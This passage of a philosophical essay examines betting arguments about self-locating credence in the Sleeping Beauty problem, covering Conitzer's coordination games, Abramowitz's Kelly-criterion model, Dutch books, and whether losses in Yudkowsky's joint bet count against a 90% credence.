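Only thirders who follow CDT avoid all of these books, but Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, urges caution about treating results of this kind as evidence for a credence, which here would be 90%. ("De se" is another term for self-locating.) He is replying to James Shaw, who describes a game in which thirders make $200 when they could have averaged $250 and takes this as evidence against thirding. Conitzer responds with a game that contains no coin.

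Beauty wakes three times, without remembering the other wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. She is sure that her other two choices match each other. Pressing Right now therefore earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whether the other two choices are both Left ($300 instead of $200) or both Right ($100 instead of nothing). If she follows CDT, she presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned her $200. Her credences are not to blame for the loss, because she is uncertain only about the day and about her own choices.

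Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads, Beauty plays the same game. On tails, she also wakes three times but gets $100 for each Left. A Beauty who correctly gives heads 99% still presses Right and makes $99 on average. A Beauty who has the probabilities backwards, and gives tails 99%, presses Left and averages

(0.99 × $200) + (0.01 × $300) = $201.

Her credence is badly wrong, but she makes twice as much money.

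The trouble comes from coordinating choices across wakings. In what Conitzer calls additive games, each choice adds the same amount to the total regardless of the other choices, and a thirder who follows CDT does as well as the best plan. Separate bets in the green rooms are additive, but Yudkowsky's joint bet is not, because the effect of one copy's refusal depends on what the other green copies do. If they all accept, the refusal forgoes $12 on heads or saves $52 on tails. If another copy has already refused, it changes nothing. Yudkowsky's bet is therefore the kind of game from which it is hardest to learn about credences.

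Conitzer also considers a Beauty who cares only about chocolate she gets immediately. Her acts should match her beliefs, because she doesn't care about anything that happens at other wakings. But he admits that such a restricted case may not tell us much more than the original problem did. Suppose each green copy gets chocolate for guessing the coin correctly. How often guessing heads earns chocolate still depends on whether one counts copies or runs, which was already in dispute.

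### Betting a share of one's wealth

In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) objects to the assumption that Beauty should maximise her expected winnings. Suppose a coin toss either adds 50% to your money or takes away 40%. The average result is a gain of 5%. But one win and one loss multiply your money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so if you keep staking all of it, you should expect it to shrink towards nothing. Abramowitz thinks someone who makes a series of bets should instead maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, a policy known as the Kelly criterion. An even bet of any fixed size does not improve that rate, so a Beauty who follows the criterion would refuse Hitchcock's tickets.

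In Abramowitz's model, Beauty repeats the experiment many times and carries her wealth over from each run to the next. She can't borrow, and she chooses what fraction of her wealth to stake without knowing how much she has. If she bets a fraction b on tails at even odds each time she wakes, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − b once, and tails multiplies it by 1 + b twice. Beforehand, her growth rate per run is

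1/2 log(1 − b) + 1/2 × 2 log(1 + b).

When she wakes, a thirder maximises

1/3 log(1 − b) + 2/3 log(1 + b).

The first expression is one and a half times the second, so both are highest when b is 1/3, and she keeps to her plan. On Sunday, she stakes nothing on a fair coin at even odds.

Abramowitz also lets an experimenter set the stakes, and proves that no Dutch book works against a thirder who accepts only bets that raise her expected growth rate. If she accepts all the bets, the factors by which her wealth changes on heads and on tails must multiply to more than 1, so she can't lose on both. A halfer can be made to lose whichever way the coin lands. On Sunday she takes a bet that doubles her money on tails and costs her just over a third of it on heads. At each waking she takes a bet that adds half on heads and costs her just under a third on tails. She loses slightly on heads, and on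 tails, when she wakes twice, she ends with about 2 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/9, of what she started with.

Both proofs assume that Beauty considers each waking bet separately, as a follower of CDT would. A halfer who counts the tails loss at both wakings will refuse the waking bet. A thirder who counts the tails result at both wakings can still lose for certain. She will accept a bet at each waking that takes half her money on heads and adds 20% on tails, along with a Sunday bet that adds 90% on heads and takes 40% on tails. Together they leave her with 95% of her money on heads and about 86% on tails. So Briggs's pairing still holds when the bets are judged by growth instead of winnings, and a thirder must still follow CDT to avoid a certain loss.

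The result doesn't remove the reversal in Yudkowsky's bet. In Abramowitz's model, each extra waking on tails multiplies Beauty's wealth again, but Yudkowsky's experimenter settles the bet once however many copies agree to it, so the extra green copies on heads don't increase the winnings. Suppose the group has a fund of $1,000. Winning $12 multiplies the fund by 1.012, and losing $52 multiplies it by 0.948. By the ex ante probabilities, accepting shrinks the fund by about 2% a run. A copy that is 90% sure of heads and treats its answer as settling the bet expects the fund to grow by about 0.5%, so it still accepts against the plan. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to maximise growth in any case, since it values every paperclip equally.

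### A sure loss and an inferior plan

Yudkowsky's bet isn't a Dutch book, because the copies win $12 on heads. Accepting it is only an inferior plan, one worth less than refusing by the ex ante probabilities. An agent that started with a credence in heads above 81% would have wanted its copies to accept, but no credence about the coin could make a sure loss attractive.

The difference matters less than it seems to, because a side bet can turn any inferior plan into a sure loss. Suppose heads and tails are equally likely, and a plan pays a on heads and b on tails, for an average loss of v. The experimenter offers the earlier self a side bet that pays −a − v on heads and −b − v on tails. This bet pays nothing on average, so the earlier self will take it if the experimenter adds a cent. Together, the plan and the side bet then lose v minus the cent, whichever way the coin lands. The side bet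 that made the copies' $19 loss certain worked this way, with $1 added instead of a cent.

Even a certain loss doesn't show whether the earlier self or the copies made the mistake. The group loses because they bet on the same coin at different odds. It would stop losing if the copies bet at even odds, but also if the earlier self bet as though heads were 90% likely. Nobody recommends the second remedy, because there is no evidence for heads before the experiment, but that reason comes from the evidence and not from the bets. The copies' odds also depend on more than their credence. They accept the bet because they are 90% sure of heads, treat their answers as linked, credit their own answer with the whole result, and choose by expected value. The loss comes from combining all four with even odds beforehand, so it doesn't show that the 90% credence is the mistake.

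An inferior plan supports the same conclusion only if the plan's ex ante value also still matters to someone who has seen the walls, which DiGiovanni denies. Neither standard is enough to reject the credence, because people who draw green marbles and treat their answers as linked are right to be 90% sure, even though they would make the same bets and suffer the same losses.

Losing bets can still count against the 90% if one has independent reasons to accept the other assumptions that lead to the losses. Someone certain that EDT is correct, that copies should choose by expected value, and that they should keep to their earlier plans can infer that perfect copies should stay at 50%. But someone more certain of the 90%, perhaps because of the copy that wakes in the dark and wonders about its walls, can use the same losses as evidence against EDT, choosing by expected value, or keeping to earlier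 plans.

Briggs separates Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal self-doubt, where an agent doesn't trust its own future opinions. In the rooms case, even self-doubt about the credence would be misplaced, because the earlier self expects nine out of ten green copies to be right about the coin over many runs. It would gladly let each of them bet privately on heads at even odds, and only wants to stop them from accepting the joint bet.
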